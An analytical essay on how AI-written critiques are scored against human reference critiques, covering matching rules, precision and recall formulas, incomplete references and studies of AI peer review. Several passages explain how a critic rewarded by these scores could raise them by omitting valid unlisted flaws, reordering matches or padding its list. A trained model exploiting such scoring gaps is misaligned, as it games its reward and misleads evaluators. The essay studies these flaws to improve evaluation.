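From this they conclude that human critiques are less comprehensive than GPT-4's but contain significantly fewer mistakes. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because it requires counts of inaccurate criticisms per critique, not their share of each critic's faults. If misses make up a larger share of a critic's faults, inaccurate criticisms have to make up a smaller share, even if there are just as many of them. People would have made more inaccurate criticisms than GPT-4-turbo if their critiques had about 21% more faults in total, which is quite possible, since the human critiques averaged only 5.61.

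The same people did better than GPT-4-turbo on tasks that didn't need a grader to read their prose. They were more accurate when they scored responses (67.69 against 63.54) and picked the better of two (60.67% against 57.33%), and more of their corrections to maths and code passed (75.69% against 69.67%). Lan and colleagues say the annotators' written critiques scored low partly because they contained fewer comments and kept them general. Some of the annotators also lacked specialist knowledge, so their results don't show the best that people can do.

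### Do better-scored critiques lead to better corrections?

If the score measures something useful, a higher-scoring critique should help a model fix the response. Lan and colleagues present this as a check on their scoring and report that revisions improve as feedback quality rises.

The best evidence comes from maths and code, where corrections can be checked against a correct answer or a set of tests, without relying on a grader's judgment. *CRITICBENCH* compares a model's corrections of flawed solutions when it has no critique, its own critique, or the reference critique. The second column shows average scores for the model's own critiques on the same four tasks.

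| Model | Score of its own critiques | Pass rate with no critique | With its own critique | With the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 7.53 | 60.67% | 52.17% | 69.67% |
| InternLM2-20B-Chat | 5.01 | 5.67% | 10.33% | 50.50% |
| Claude-instant | 4.57 | 24.84% | 20.17% | 50.00% |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 4.50 | 14.83% | 7.83% | 54.67% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.34 | 18.67% | 21.00% | 64.00% |
| DeepSeek-67B-Chat | 4.15 | 21.00% | 21.83% | 55.00% |
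| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.75 | 14.34% | 14.00% | 43.34% |

The reference critiques helped every model, most of them enormously. But among the critiques that models wrote themselves, higher scores did not go with larger benefits. GPT-4-turbo's critiques had by far the highest score and did the most harm, lowering its pass rate by 8.5 points compared with no critique. DeepSeek's scored 4.15 and made almost no difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4-turbo, which already fixed most of the solutions without a critique, so its pass rate had further to fall. Still, it is hard to call a critique nearly as good as the reference if the model would have done better without it.

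The results suggest that the scale is very uneven. GPT-4-turbo's critiques differ from the references by less than half a point on the 10-point scale but by 17.5 points in the pass rate. A critic could also average 7.53 by writing mostly excellent critiques and a few that blame the wrong step, and those few could ruin solutions that the model would otherwise have fixed. Lan and colleagues also sort critiques into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10) scores, which is more informative than an average. GPT-4-turbo's critiques rarely fell into the low group, but even a critique in the high group can point to the wrong line of code.

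The references for maths and code also had an advantage over every critic, because GPT-4-turbo saw the correct answer when it drafted them. Deleting mentions of that answer could hardly remove what GPT-4-turbo had learned from it. For example, a reference might point out that a solution should have applied the discount before the tax, which doesn't mention the answer but leaves only arithmetic to do. That would explain why GPT-3.5-turbo, which fixed 18.67% of the solutions on its own, nearly caught up with GPT-4-turbo when both had the references. The experiment is good evidence that a correct diagnosis helps a model correct its work, but much weaker evidence that a critique scored 7 is more useful than one scored 5.

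For the other five tasks, no answer key backed the references, and the grader scored the corrections from 1 to 10. The averages across models were 5.16 without a critique, 5.48 with the model's own and 7.12 with the reference. This is the expected order, but the grader compared each correction with a reference correction that GPT-4 had drafted from the reference critique, so a model that followed the same critique was likely to produce something similar. GPT-4-turbo didn't fit the pattern, averaging 8.00 with its own critiques and 7.69 with the references. *CRITICBENCH* attributes this to the quality of its critiques, which averaged 8.09 on these tasks, slightly better than the references. But GPT-4-turbo averaged 7.86 with no critique, also better than with the references, and a difference in critique quality can't explain that.

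## Matching objections one by one

The alternative to a single score like CriticEval's is to split both critiques into objections and count the matching pairs. Usually a language model splits them, or the critic has to write its objections as a list. The score depends on the matching rule, which specifies how similar two objections must be, how many matches each may have, and what to divide the number of pairs by.

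### MetaJudge, step by step

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes one such rule in detail. Its scoring method, MetaJudge, compares a model's reasons for preferring one of two responses with a checklist of human objections to the same pair. It has four steps:

1. The critic lists its reasons, starting with the most important, and then picks a response. In tests, every critic has to give the same number of reasons, such as five.
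2. For each listed objection, the grader finds the critic's closest counterpart and gives the pair a match score from 0 to 1.
3. The method selects the pairs with the highest total score, using each objection at most once.
4. It divides this total by the number of listed objections, then averages the results over all cases.

The result is a kind of recall with partial credit. A full match scores 1, a match that lacks only minor details 0.75, one that misses several key points 0.5, and one that barely touches on the problem 0.25. Missing and contradictory objections score 0, as do vague ones, such as calling something illogical without saying where. The grader is given only the two lists, not the responses, so it can't check whether an objection is true.

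One published case involves a story based on the manga *Naruto*. Human evaluators objected that one version confusingly used the name Hinata for both a dragon and an existing character. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote only that this version "has a Hinata dragon", which scored 0.25. Its critique matched neither of the other two objections, so its score for the case was 0.25 / 3, or 8.3%.

The third step matters when one objection could match two others. Suppose the escargot reference lists "no cooking steps" and "does not answer the question". A critic objects first that the user wanted full cooking instructions and got storage advice, and second that there is no oven step. The first objection might score 1 against "no cooking steps" and 0.75 against "does not answer the question", and the second might score 0.75 and 0. Matching the highest-scoring pair first gives a total of 1, because the second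 objection can then only match "does not answer the question", which adds 0. Swapping the matches gives 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, so MetaJudge should choose that.

But the published prompt doesn't give the method enough information to do so, because the grader names only one counterpart for each listed objection. Here the critic's first objection is the best counterpart for both. The grader would never report the 0.75 for the oven objection, so the total would stay at 1. This probably makes little difference when the objections are distinct, but it can lower the score of a critic who opens with a broad objection and follows it with specific ones.

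### The same choice for different reasons

The paper's main example shows how much this method can add to checking the verdict. A user asked for "powerful ads" for something called Tips, based on the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Response A has four slogans with hashtags. Response B has three labelled slogans, described in the heading as fewer than 100 characters.

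The human checklist has four objections. Response A leaves out the name "Tips", uses hashtags, and exceeds 100 characters, while response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B, as the human evaluators did, so checking only their verdicts would give them equal marks.

The reasons o3-mini gave included that B describes its ads as under 100 characters while A doesn't mention a limit, that B uses emoji, and that A doesn't separate its versions clearly. The first comes close to the listed objection about length, but it is based on a heading rather than the length of the slogans. o3-mini scored 0 out of 4.

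o3 objected that A breaks the limit and never mentions Tips. It also wrote that A includes "play in advance" but fails the major constraints, whereas B omits the phrase but does better on length and name. This last reason touches on three of the listed objections. Since o3's other reasons already cover length and name, the best assignment pairs it with the missing idea, for a score of 3 out of 4. Full credit seems a little generous, because o3 mentioned the missing phrase only as a concession while arguing for B.

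The checklist is also imperfect. Three of A's four slogans exceed 100 characters only if the hashtags count. Two of the four listed objections depend on the hashtags, so a critic who overlooks them could lose half the available points. Still, o3's 75% is a very good result, since the best of the 19 models in the paper's main evaluation averaged about 40%.

### One partner or several

The one-to-one rule prevents a critic from collecting several matches with one vague remark. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen without the rule. In the study, three models reviewed 50 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and 31 papers that later appeared in *Nature Communications*. GPT-5.5 then compared the models' reviews with human ones, and could match one remark with several others. On one paper, it matched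 one broad remark of praise by Llama 4 Scout with six human remarks, where a one-to-one rule would have allowed only one match.

Fichtl and colleagues kept the looser rule but stopped counting praise. They found the problem much weaker for criticism, which usually concerns a specific limitation. That is plausible, but an objection that a paper's experiments are insufficient could still match every request for another experiment. The only safeguard is the instruction that the grader match two objections only if they make the same specific point.

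One-to-one matching penalizes a critic for being concise. CriticEval's reference for the Koldskål recipe makes about two points in four numbered objections. A critic that made both points clearly in two objections would get 2 out of 4 under a one-to-one rule, but 4 out of 4 if each could match several reference objections. So the rule works best with references that contain no duplicates, like MetaJudge's checklists.

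PeerReview Bench, from Kim and colleagues, deliberately keeps duplicate objections. It pools the best objections from up to three human reviewers and counts each one as found if any of the critic's objections matches it. If two reviewers raised the same problem, a critic that raises it too gets credit twice. Kim and colleagues defend this by arguing that agreement between reviewers is a sign of importance. That seems reasonable if the reviewers are independent, though counting duplicates also favours the objections that are easiest to notice.

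A one-to-one rule would hardly work there anyway. The median paper has 8 listed objections and the longest list has 36, but critics can normally raise only five. A perfect critic could therefore match at most 63% of the objections to the median paper and 14% of those on the longest list. MetaJudge has a milder version of this problem, since some of its checklists have seven items and five reasons can match at most 71% of them.

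### Limits on the number of objections

The number of objections per paper needs a limit, because adding an objection never lowers recall. On PeerReview Bench, raising the maximum from 5 to 15 increased GPT-5.4's recall from 26.6% to 42.3%, even though the model's average rose only from 3.6 objections to 7.4. Recall should therefore be reported with the limit used.

MetaJudge fixes the number of reasons each critic gives, so a critic can't inflate recall with a long list. If every critic gives five, precision is just the number of matches divided by five, so it adds no information beyond the match count.

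Fichtl and colleagues let the critics write as much as they liked and corrected for length afterwards. GPT-5's reviews made a median of 36 separate points, compared with 11 in human reviews. For ICLR, GPT-5 raised 52% of the weaknesses in the human reviews, whereas a human reviewer raised 27% of the weaknesses in the other human reviews. For *Nature Communications*, the figures were 33% and 14%.

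To remove the advantage of length, the researchers averaged the critic's coverage over all possible selections of K of its objections, where K is the average number of weaknesses that one human reviewer raised on the paper. If a critic makes 30 objections and K is 10, a listed objection that only one of the 30 matches counts as found in a third of the selections. With this correction, GPT-5's coverage was about the same as the human reviewers'.

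The two solutions test different skills. Averaging over selections measures how good a critic's typical objection is and ignores order, so a critic gains nothing by putting its best objections first. Limiting a critic to five objections tests whether it can decide which flaws matter most. The second test seems closer to what a reader wants from a critique, although it doesn't show how many more problems the critic could have found.

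### Turning the pairs into a score

Two methods can agree on every match and still give very different scores. The table below applies several formulas to the escargot critique, in which the reference has four objections, the critic raises five, and three match.

| Formula | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 3 / 4 | 0.75 |
| Precision, if only listed objections count as right | 3 / 5 | 0.60 |
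| F1 | 6 / 9 | 0.67 |
| Average precision, matching objections first | (1 + 1 + 1) / 4 | 0.75 |
| Average precision, matching objections last | (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 | 0.36 |
| Keypoint-F1 | 6 / 7 | 0.86 |

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses average precision for training, where it doesn't limit the number of reasons. Average precision goes down the critic's list and, at each matching objection, takes the share of objections so far that match. It then divides the sum of these shares by the number of objections in the reference list. If the critic opens with the two objections that aren't in the reference list, the first match comes third and adds only 1/3 to the sum.

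The researchers chose this formula to encourage reward models to put the most important reasons first. But the checklist doesn't rank its objections, so the formula rewards putting matching reasons first, whether or not they are important. Opening with a trivial listed objection raises the score as much as opening with a fatal one. The formula also doesn't discourage padding at the end of the list, because an extra objection there raises the score if it matches and doesn't lower it otherwise, whereas F1 would fall with each one that failed to match.

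Partial matches are another weak point. The published formula counts an objection as matched if it belongs to one of the chosen pairs, with no minimum match score. Read literally, the formula gives a match worth 0.25 in the tests full credit in training.

Keypoint-F1, from *EnGRICH*, works from the reference instead of the critic's list. A model labels each listed objection as matched, missing (which includes incomplete coverage) or incorrect, meaning that the critic raised it but got it wrong. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect objections, the definitions are:

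precision = m / (m + e)

recall = m / (m + u + e)

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An incorrect objection lowers both precision and recall, while a missing one lowers only recall. If the critic matches three objections from a list of five, misses one and gets one wrong, the score is 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. If the critic had left out the incorrect objection, two would be missing and the score would rise to 6 / 8, or 0.75. Leaving out an objection therefore scores higher than getting it wrong, as long as the critic has matched at least one other. With no matches, the score is 0 either way.

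"Precision" here is, unusually, the share of the *listed* objections addressed by the critic that it got right, so objections outside the list don't affect the score. The escargot critic, with three objections matched and one missing, gets a Keypoint-F1 of 0.86. It would still get 0.86 if it added the true objection that the response doesn't specify whether the snails are alive, or the false one that snails are poisonous. Keypoint-F1 therefore penalizes neither valid unlisted objections nor invented ones. Since it also has no one-to-one rule, a critic can raise any number of objections without a direct penalty.

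### Counting only the core objections

All these formulas give every listed objection the same weight. One remedy is to discard minor objections before matching. Wang and colleagues tested this by having a grader extract either all the objections in the human and model critiques or only the core ones. In one of their examples, the critiques compare two messages to a friend who has lost a job. A reward model raised a nitpick, that "I'm so sorry to hear" in one message might sound too sombre. The human objected that the other message dismissed the friend's feelings, with lines such as "Don't stress too much".

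The table shows how many of the 49 labelled critiques each measure judged correctly.

| Grader | Recall, all | Recall, core | Precision, all | Precision, core | F1, all | F1, core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 | 45 | 39 | 44 | 42 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40 | 42 | 36 | 40 | 38 | 42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37 | 36 | 38 | 37 | 37 | 36 |

For the two stronger graders, dropping minor objections helped precision most. This is probably because people who write short critiques often leave out small faults, so a model that mentions them has more unmatched objections. Recall doesn't count those, so it had less to gain. The differences amount to at most five critiques, so they are only suggestive. GPT-4o mini did slightly worse on every measure when using only core objections, perhaps because it couldn't reliably tell which ones were core.

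Deciding which objections to count can matter more than matching them. In the escargot case, a grader might consider "does not answer the question" the only core objection in the reference. The critic never made that point directly, so its score could fall to 0. Another grader might keep all four listed objections and drop only the critic's remark about serving instructions, which would give an F1 of 6 / 8, or 0.75.

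For training, Wang and colleagues chose F1 on core objections, with GPT-5 mini as the grader to save money. A critique earns a yes-or-no reward if its F1 is above 0.5 and its verdict is right. Because the lists of core objections are so short, the exact cut-off has a large effect. If both critiques have two core objections and one pair matches, F1 is exactly 0.5 and the critique fails. If the critic leaves out its unmatched objection, F1 rises to 0.67 and the critique passes, with the same reward as a perfect one.

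Fichtl and colleagues kept the minor objections but reported coverage separately by seriousness. GPT-5 raised 46% of the weaknesses labelled essential, 34% of those whose correction would substantially improve the paper, and 12% of the minor ones. Separate figures are more informative than one average and don't require deciding which objections to discard. But GPT-5.5 assigned the labels from the text of the reviews, without seeing the papers, so they partly reflect how serious each reviewer made a problem sound.

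### How similar two objections must be

Kim and colleagues define levels of similarity between two objections. At the first level, the objections share a *target*, the part of the paper they are about. At the second, they also make the same *criticism* of it. At the third, they support that criticism with the same *evidence*, such as the same quotation from the methods section. In an example similar to theirs, one reviewer objects that a figure lacks error bars, and another that its colours are hard to distinguish. These objections share a target but make different criticisms, since fixing one problem would not fix the other.

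The choice of level can change a study's conclusion. The table shows the share of one human reviewer's objections that other reviewers also raised, corrected for the estimated error rates of the matching model, GPT-5.4.

| Compared with one human reviewer | Same target | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

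At the first level, where two objections match if they target the same part of the paper, an AI reviewer appears far better than a second human at anticipating the first human's objections. The difference almost disappears at the second level, where the complaint must also be the same, although the AI reviewers raised fewer objections, averaging 4.2 per review compared with 8.8 for people. In more than half of the AI reviewers' first-level matches with human objections, the AI reviewer made a different complaint about the same part of the paper.

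Matching by target can even reward a critic for saying the opposite of the reference. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* includes a case about Margaret Thatcher and hypnosis in which the human checklist lists an irrelevant discussion of metaphor as a flaw in the response, but DeepSeek-R1 praised the response for explaining the metaphor. A rule based on targets would count the praise as a match, but MetaJudge gave it a 0.

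The third level is too strict for most purposes. Among pairs of human and AI objections that made the same criticism, only about 6% also used the same evidence. Two people can notice the same missing control from different sentences, and an author would have to make the same correction either way. Kim and colleagues therefore count two objections as similar if they reach at least the second level, and PeerReview Bench uses the same threshold. MetaJudge is somewhat stricter, because a critic can lose part of the credit for omitting supporting details.

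Even with a sensible threshold, individual matches may be wrong. Fichtl and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's matching with a much cheaper method, which represents each objection's meaning as a list of numbers and matches objections whose lists are close enough. Average coverage was almost identical, at 0.37 with GPT-5.5 and 0.36 with the cheaper method. But the agreement between the two methods' sets of matched pairs was only 0.39, and their scores for individual papers had a correlation of only 0.50. The cheaper method may be good enough to estimate average coverage over many papers, but not to identify which listed objections a critic missed.

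## How incomplete references mark down valid objections

An incomplete reference distorts the score even if the grader makes no matching mistakes. The size of the distortion depends on how many flaws the reference leaves out and which ones.

### The penalty on precision

Let v be the share of a critic's objections that are valid, and c the probability that a valid objection appears in the reference. Suppose also that the reference contains no wrong objections, so an invalid objection never finds a match. Of n objections, vn are valid, and the reference contains cvn of those. If every unlisted objection counts as wrong, then:

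measured precision = cvn / n = c × v

A critic with nine valid objections out of ten has a measured precision of 0.90 against a complete reference. That falls to 0.45 if the reference contains half of the critic's valid objections, and to 0.27 if it contains 30% of them. Even if all of a critic's objections are valid, its measured precision can't exceed the fraction of them that the reference contains.

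If c were the same for every critic, all scores would shrink by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same, but real improvements would be harder to detect. With c at 0.3, a critic's score rises by only 0.03 when its share of valid objections goes from 80% to 90%.

But c also differs between critics, and is higher for those that look for the same things as the reference's author. A critic with v = 0.7 and c = 0.6 scores 0.42, while a more accurate critic with v = 0.9 and c = 0.3 scores only 0.27.

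Kim and colleagues' analysis of *Nature* reviews suggests that c can vary widely. They paired objections to the same paper from different reviewers and estimated how often the two made the same criticism. The objections matched in 3.4% of pairs from two humans, 5.1% of pairs from a human and an AI, and 20.9% of pairs from two different AIs. The gap is partly because the AI reviewers wrote short lists of major flaws. But even allowing for list length, an AI reviewer's objection had about 0.9 counterparts in another AI's review, while a human's had about 0.3 in another human's. A model-drafted reference therefore probably contains many more of another model's valid objections than a human-written one would.

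### When recall is wrong too

Recall ignores unlisted objections. If the listed flaws are a random sample of all the flaws, an incomplete list makes recall noisier but does not bias it. A critic that finds a third of all flaws will still, on average, find a third of the listed ones.

Reference authors don't sample at random, however. They write down what they notice, and some flaws are easier to notice than others. If flaw i has a probability r_i of being in the reference and a probability q_i of being in the critique, expected recall is roughly:

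measured recall = Σ r_i q_i / Σ r_i

Measured recall is an average of the critic's chances of finding each flaw, with extra weight on the flaws that the reference's author was likely to find. It is too high if the author and critic tend to notice the same flaws, and too low if they tend to notice different ones.

Suppose a response has 4 obvious flaws and 8 subtle ones. The reference's author has an 80% chance of finding each obvious flaw and a 10% chance of finding each subtle one, so the reference lists 4 flaws on average. A critic with the same chances also finds an average of 4 of the 12, so its true recall is 0.33. But the critique and the reference will share an average of 2.64 flaws, so the critic's recall measured against the reference is about 2.64 / 4, or 0.66.

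Now take a critic that finds 10% of the obvious flaws and 45% of the subtle ones. It also finds 4 of the 12 on average, but only 0.68 of those are in the reference, so its measured recall is about 0.17. The first critic scores almost four times as high, even though both find the same number of flaws. This difference is partly fair if the obvious flaws are also the serious ones, but they may not be.

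Critics and human reviewers seem to converge on serious flaws. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, Wu (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 20 computer architecture papers. The AI reviews covered 96% of the human comments labelled major, 86% of the moderate ones and 41% of the minor ones. Fichtl and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5, but with much lower coverage. In the *Nature* data, one AI reviewer covered 26.9% of all human objections, but 36.3% of those that experts rated correct, significant and well supported. This is what one would expect if some flaws attract nearly everyone's attention, although serious flaws aren't always obvious. Recall against a human reference therefore probably overstates the share of all the flaws in a text that a typical critic finds.

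### How two critics can swap places

Together, these errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose a response has 12 flaws and the reference lists 4 of them. Critic A raises 3 listed objections, 1 valid unlisted one and 1 wrong one. Critic B raises 2 listed objections, 5 valid unlisted ones (including the one A found) and 1 wrong one.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured precision | 3 / 5 = 0.60 | 2 / 8 = 0.25 |
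| Measured recall | 3 / 4 = 0.75 | 2 / 4 = 0.50 |
| **Measured F1** | **0.67** | **0.33** |
| True precision | 4 / 5 = 0.80 | 7 / 8 = 0.88 |
| True recall | 4 / 12 = 0.33 | 7 / 12 = 0.58 |
| **True F1** | **0.47** | **0.70** |

B finds nearly twice as many flaws as A and makes no more mistakes, yet A looks twice as good by the measured scores. Both critics lose precision, but B loses far more, because the reference contains only 2 of B's 7 valid objections (c = 0.29), compared with 3 of A's 4 (c = 0.75). A's measured recall is also more than twice its true recall, because A finds three quarters of the listed flaws but only one of the eight unlisted ones.

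The numbers are invented. A reversal this large happens only when the reference is short and the two critics have quite different habits. Smaller gaps between critics reverse more easily.

Incomplete references may do more harm in training than in ranking, because a model rewarded with this score learns to leave out flaws that people don't usually mention. If B deleted its five valid unlisted objections, it would have 2 matches among 3 objections. Its measured F1 would rise from 0.33 to 0.57, while its true F1 would fall from 0.70 to 0.27.

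### Are unlisted objections valid?

The penalty matters only if critics raise many valid objections that the reference lacks. Most comparisons with human reviews can't show whether they do, because nobody judged the unmatched objections. Kim and colleagues could check, because their scientists had rated every objection in both the human and the AI reviews.

They estimate that 26.0% of the AI reviewers' objections had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. The scientists rated 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the objections that did have a counterpart, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The unmatched objections were just as well supported (93.5% had sufficient evidence, against 93.2%) but somewhat less important. Among the correct ones, 57.6% got the top rating for significance, compared with 63.5% of the matched ones.

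One unmatched objection came from GPT-5.2's review of a physics paper that used neural networks to represent the electrons in a solid. The central formula in the main text didn't agree with the printed algorithm, and the code supported two ways of doing the calculation, so a reader couldn't tell which one the authors had used. No other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this. The scientist who rated the objection was impressed, and admitted that they don't regularly read code during a review because it takes too long. A reference written by reviewers who don't regularly read code would leave out most flaws of this kind.

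Multiplying these percentages approximates the result of treating a match as proof that an objection is right. The table shows shares of all AI objections, and rounding may affect the totals.

| | Rated correct | Rated not correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched a human objection | 62.5% | 11.5% | 74.0% |
| No match | 21.3% | 4.7% | 26.0% |
| Total | 83.7% | 16.3% | 100% |

The rule would wrongly reject about 21% of all the AI objections and wrongly accept about 12%, so it would misjudge about a third of them. Accepting every objection without looking at the human reviews would misjudge only 16%, so matching is a less accurate way to judge single objections here than accepting them all.

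The overall figure looks much better than that. Precision measured by matches would be 74%, not far below the 84% of objections that the scientists rated correct. The errors partly cancel because human reviewers sometimes make the same mistakes as AI reviewers, so some wrong objections also match the reference. (If w is the probability that a wrong objection appears in the reference, the formula becomes c × v + w × (1 − v).) An average can therefore look reasonable even when many of the individual decisions behind it are wrong.

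Whether the rule wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts more objections also depends on what counts as right. If an objection must be correct, highly significant and well supported, 54.8% of matched objections and 48.1% of unmatched ones pass. The rule would then wrongly reject about 13% of the AI objections and wrongly accept about 33%.

These are rough figures, for several reasons:

- The 95% confidence interval for the unmatched share runs from 15.9% to 34.5%. The share of wrong rejections could therefore be anywhere from about 13% to 28%, even before allowing for errors in the ratings.
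- GPT-5.4 decided what matched. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, it missed 9 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones. Kim and colleagues correct for these error rates, but they measured them on single pairs, whereas an AI objection counts as matched if any of more than 20 human objections matches it. That gives a false match many more chances, so the true unmatched share may be higher.
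- Most "not correct" ratings are one strict scientist's opinion, so some of the objections in that column are probably valid.
- The limit of five objections made the AI reviewers choose the most significant ones, which human reviewers are most likely to raise too.

The human critiques were also unusually complete, with up to three reviews per paper. Many more AI objections would lack a match against a single human review. If 5.1% of human–AI pairs make the same criticism and a human review contains 8.8 objections, an AI objection matches an average of 0.45 objections in one review, so at least 55% of AI objections match none. The 5.1% is very uncertain (the interval is 0.3% to 9.0%), but using only one review would clearly leave more AI objections unmatched.

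### Estimating what a reference leaves out

If two independent reviews of the same text find mostly the same flaws, they have probably missed few others. The less their findings overlap, the more flaws both have probably missed.

Biologists use this reasoning to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch is an estimate of the share of all the fish that they marked the first time. The method is called capture-recapture, and software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed, as Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) recount in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Each inspector's list of defects is a catch, and a defect on both lists is a marked fish caught again. With n1 defects on one list, n2 on the other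 and m on both, the estimated total is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives this from the number of defects that neither inspector found. If the inspectors work independently, that number should be about the product of the numbers that each found alone, divided by the number that both found. If two reviewers raise 9 objections each and share 2, each has 7 that the other lacks, so about 7 × 7 / 2 = 24.5 remain unfound. Adding the 16 that at least one reviewer found gives a total of 40.5, which is also 9 × 9 / 2.

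In the *Nature* data, one human reviewer covers 25.8% of another's objections. By the capture-recapture argument, that is also the share of all possible objections that one reviewer raises. With 8.8 objections per review, the total is about 34 per paper, and a reference based on one review omits about 74% of them. If reviewers work independently, three reviews together omit 0.742³, or about 41%.

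The table applies the same argument to the coverage that Fichtl and colleagues found among human reviewers.

| Reviews | One human's coverage of others | Omitted by one reviewer | Omitted by three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* journals (Kim and colleagues) | 25.8% | 74% | 41% |
| ICLR (Fichtl and colleagues) | 27% | 73% | 39% |
| *Nature Communications* (Fichtl and colleagues) | 14% | 86% | 64% |

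The estimates for *Nature* journals differ a lot, even though most of the papers Kim and colleagues studied also come from *Nature Communications*. So the method of splitting and matching objections probably affects the estimates as much as the reviewers do.

The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but reviewers tend to notice the same obvious ones. These appear on both lists, which raises m and lowers N. In the earlier example with 4 obvious flaws and 8 subtle ones, two reviewers with the same habits find 4 flaws each and share 2.64 on average. The formula then gives 4 × 4 / 2.64, or about 6 flaws, when there are 12. The overlap makes the list look nearly complete, although most of the subtle flaws appear in neither review.

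Kim and colleagues' data contain a sign of this. If three human reviewers raised 59% of all possible objections regardless of difficulty, about 41% of the AI reviewers' correct objections should have had no human counterpart, but the actual figure was about 25%. The AI reviewers had to pick the most important flaws, and they evidently tended to pick ones that humans also find.

Software engineers have found the same bias. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that with fewer than four inspectors no model is accurate enough, and that the estimates are substantially too low. The formula is also unstable when the lists share few objections. In the example with two lists of 9, one more shared objection would lower the estimate from 40.5 to 27, and one fewer would raise it to 81. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections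 under 48 sets of conditions and recommend Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples.

For peer review, some errors also push the estimate up. Wrong objections rarely appear on two lists, so they make the total look larger. Editors often choose reviewers with different expertise, whose objections overlap less than those of two random experts would. The 25.8% also relies on GPT-5.4 to match human objections with each other, and the hand-labelled set contained no pairs of this kind. Correcting for matching errors lowers the share of similar human pairs from 6.0% to 3.4%, with an interval that reaches zero.

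A total of 34 objections per paper is therefore only a guess, but the error would have to be implausibly large for a single review to be close to complete. Even formal inspections, whose only purpose is to find defects, found an average of 57% of the defects in code and design documents, according to a literature review that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite.

### Low overlap in a statistics course

In two smaller studies of peer review, researchers interpreted unmatched objections differently. For *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) used 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. Students had fitted models of hidden processes, such as the spread of a disease, to real data. About five other students reviewed each project, and the instructor checked their points, added more and published a combined review. Four agents built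 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with different instructions, then reviewed the same projects, making at most 15 points per review.

On average, the agents raised between 32% and 36% of the points in the human reviews. Lee and colleagues call this measure "Human Overlap" and warn that it doesn't necessarily measure quality, since a point that only the AI raised may be an insight or an error, and the human reviewers may be wrong too.

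Their counts show how severe the penalty on precision would have been. The agents made 4,088 points in total, leaving aside a few that contradicted the human reviews. Only 747 of them, or 18%, matched a human point. Nobody rated all of the other 3,341, but Lee and colleagues checked some of them by hand and found several serious errors that the human reviewers had missed:

- In an epidemic model, the program treated the number of people currently infected as if it were the number of newly reported cases. All four agents objected to this.
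- In another epidemic model, the rate at which people lost their immunity was supposed to depend on how many had recovered. The program used the number infected instead. All four agents noticed this too.
- One project compared a model with and without immigration. The program changed some settings but never rebuilt the model, so both versions almost certainly ran without immigration. Only the agent with no special instructions found this.

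In the first case, the unlisted objection was also closer to a listed one than the counts suggest. The human review had suggested that the noise modelling might be "a misfit", which was a symptom of the mistake the AI diagnosed. The matching program counted the human comment as missed and the AI's diagnosis as unlisted, so the agents lost both recall and precision for explaining a problem that people had only suspected. Lee and colleagues call this decision "not unreasonable", and it is hard to see what rule would reliably do better.

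Other unlisted points were wrong or exaggerated. One agent rejected a comparison of models because, it said, different families of models can't be compared in this way, which isn't true in general. In another project, all four agents correctly pointed out that some graphs weren't what the students called them, but overstated how much it mattered. Because these cases were hand-picked, they show that some unlisted objections are valuable, but not what share of the 3,341 are.

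The projects come from four different years, which allows a rough check of the penalty formula. In 2021, the human reviews contained an average of 5.3 points per project, and 13% of the agents' points matched one. In 2024, the human reviews averaged 9.9 points, and 20% matched. The agents and their instructions were the same, so their measured precision rose by half mainly because the reference was longer, unless the later projects also had flaws that were easier to agree on. Average recall fell from 34% to 29%, which would make sense if the short reviews contained mostly obvious flaws and the longer ones added subtler points.

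### Calling unlisted objections false alarms

Wu's study of computer architecture papers treats the human reviews as ground truth, so it counts any AI comment without a human counterpart as a false alarm. The papers were Wu's own conference submissions. Ten AI reviewers with different specialities, all built on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote an average of 94 comments on each paper. By this definition, each paper had between 4 and 54 false alarms, with an average of 29.

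Nobody checked whether these comments were wrong. Wu calls them "non-issues" in one place and, in another, possibly valid concerns that human reviewers never wrote down. Given the *Nature* results, the second, more cautious description is better, and "unlisted comments" would have been a better name. An author who reads that a tool produces 29 false alarms per paper will reasonably conclude that it wastes a lot of time, which the data don't show.

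About 31% of the AI comments were unlisted, compared with 82% in the statistics course. This doesn't mean that Wu's reviewers were more accurate, because three features of the study raise the number of matches without making any comment more valid. Wu counted a partial match, such as a comment on a related aspect of the same concern, as a full one, and allowed any number of AI comments to match a single human comment. The human reviews were also much longer, at about 34 comments per paper.

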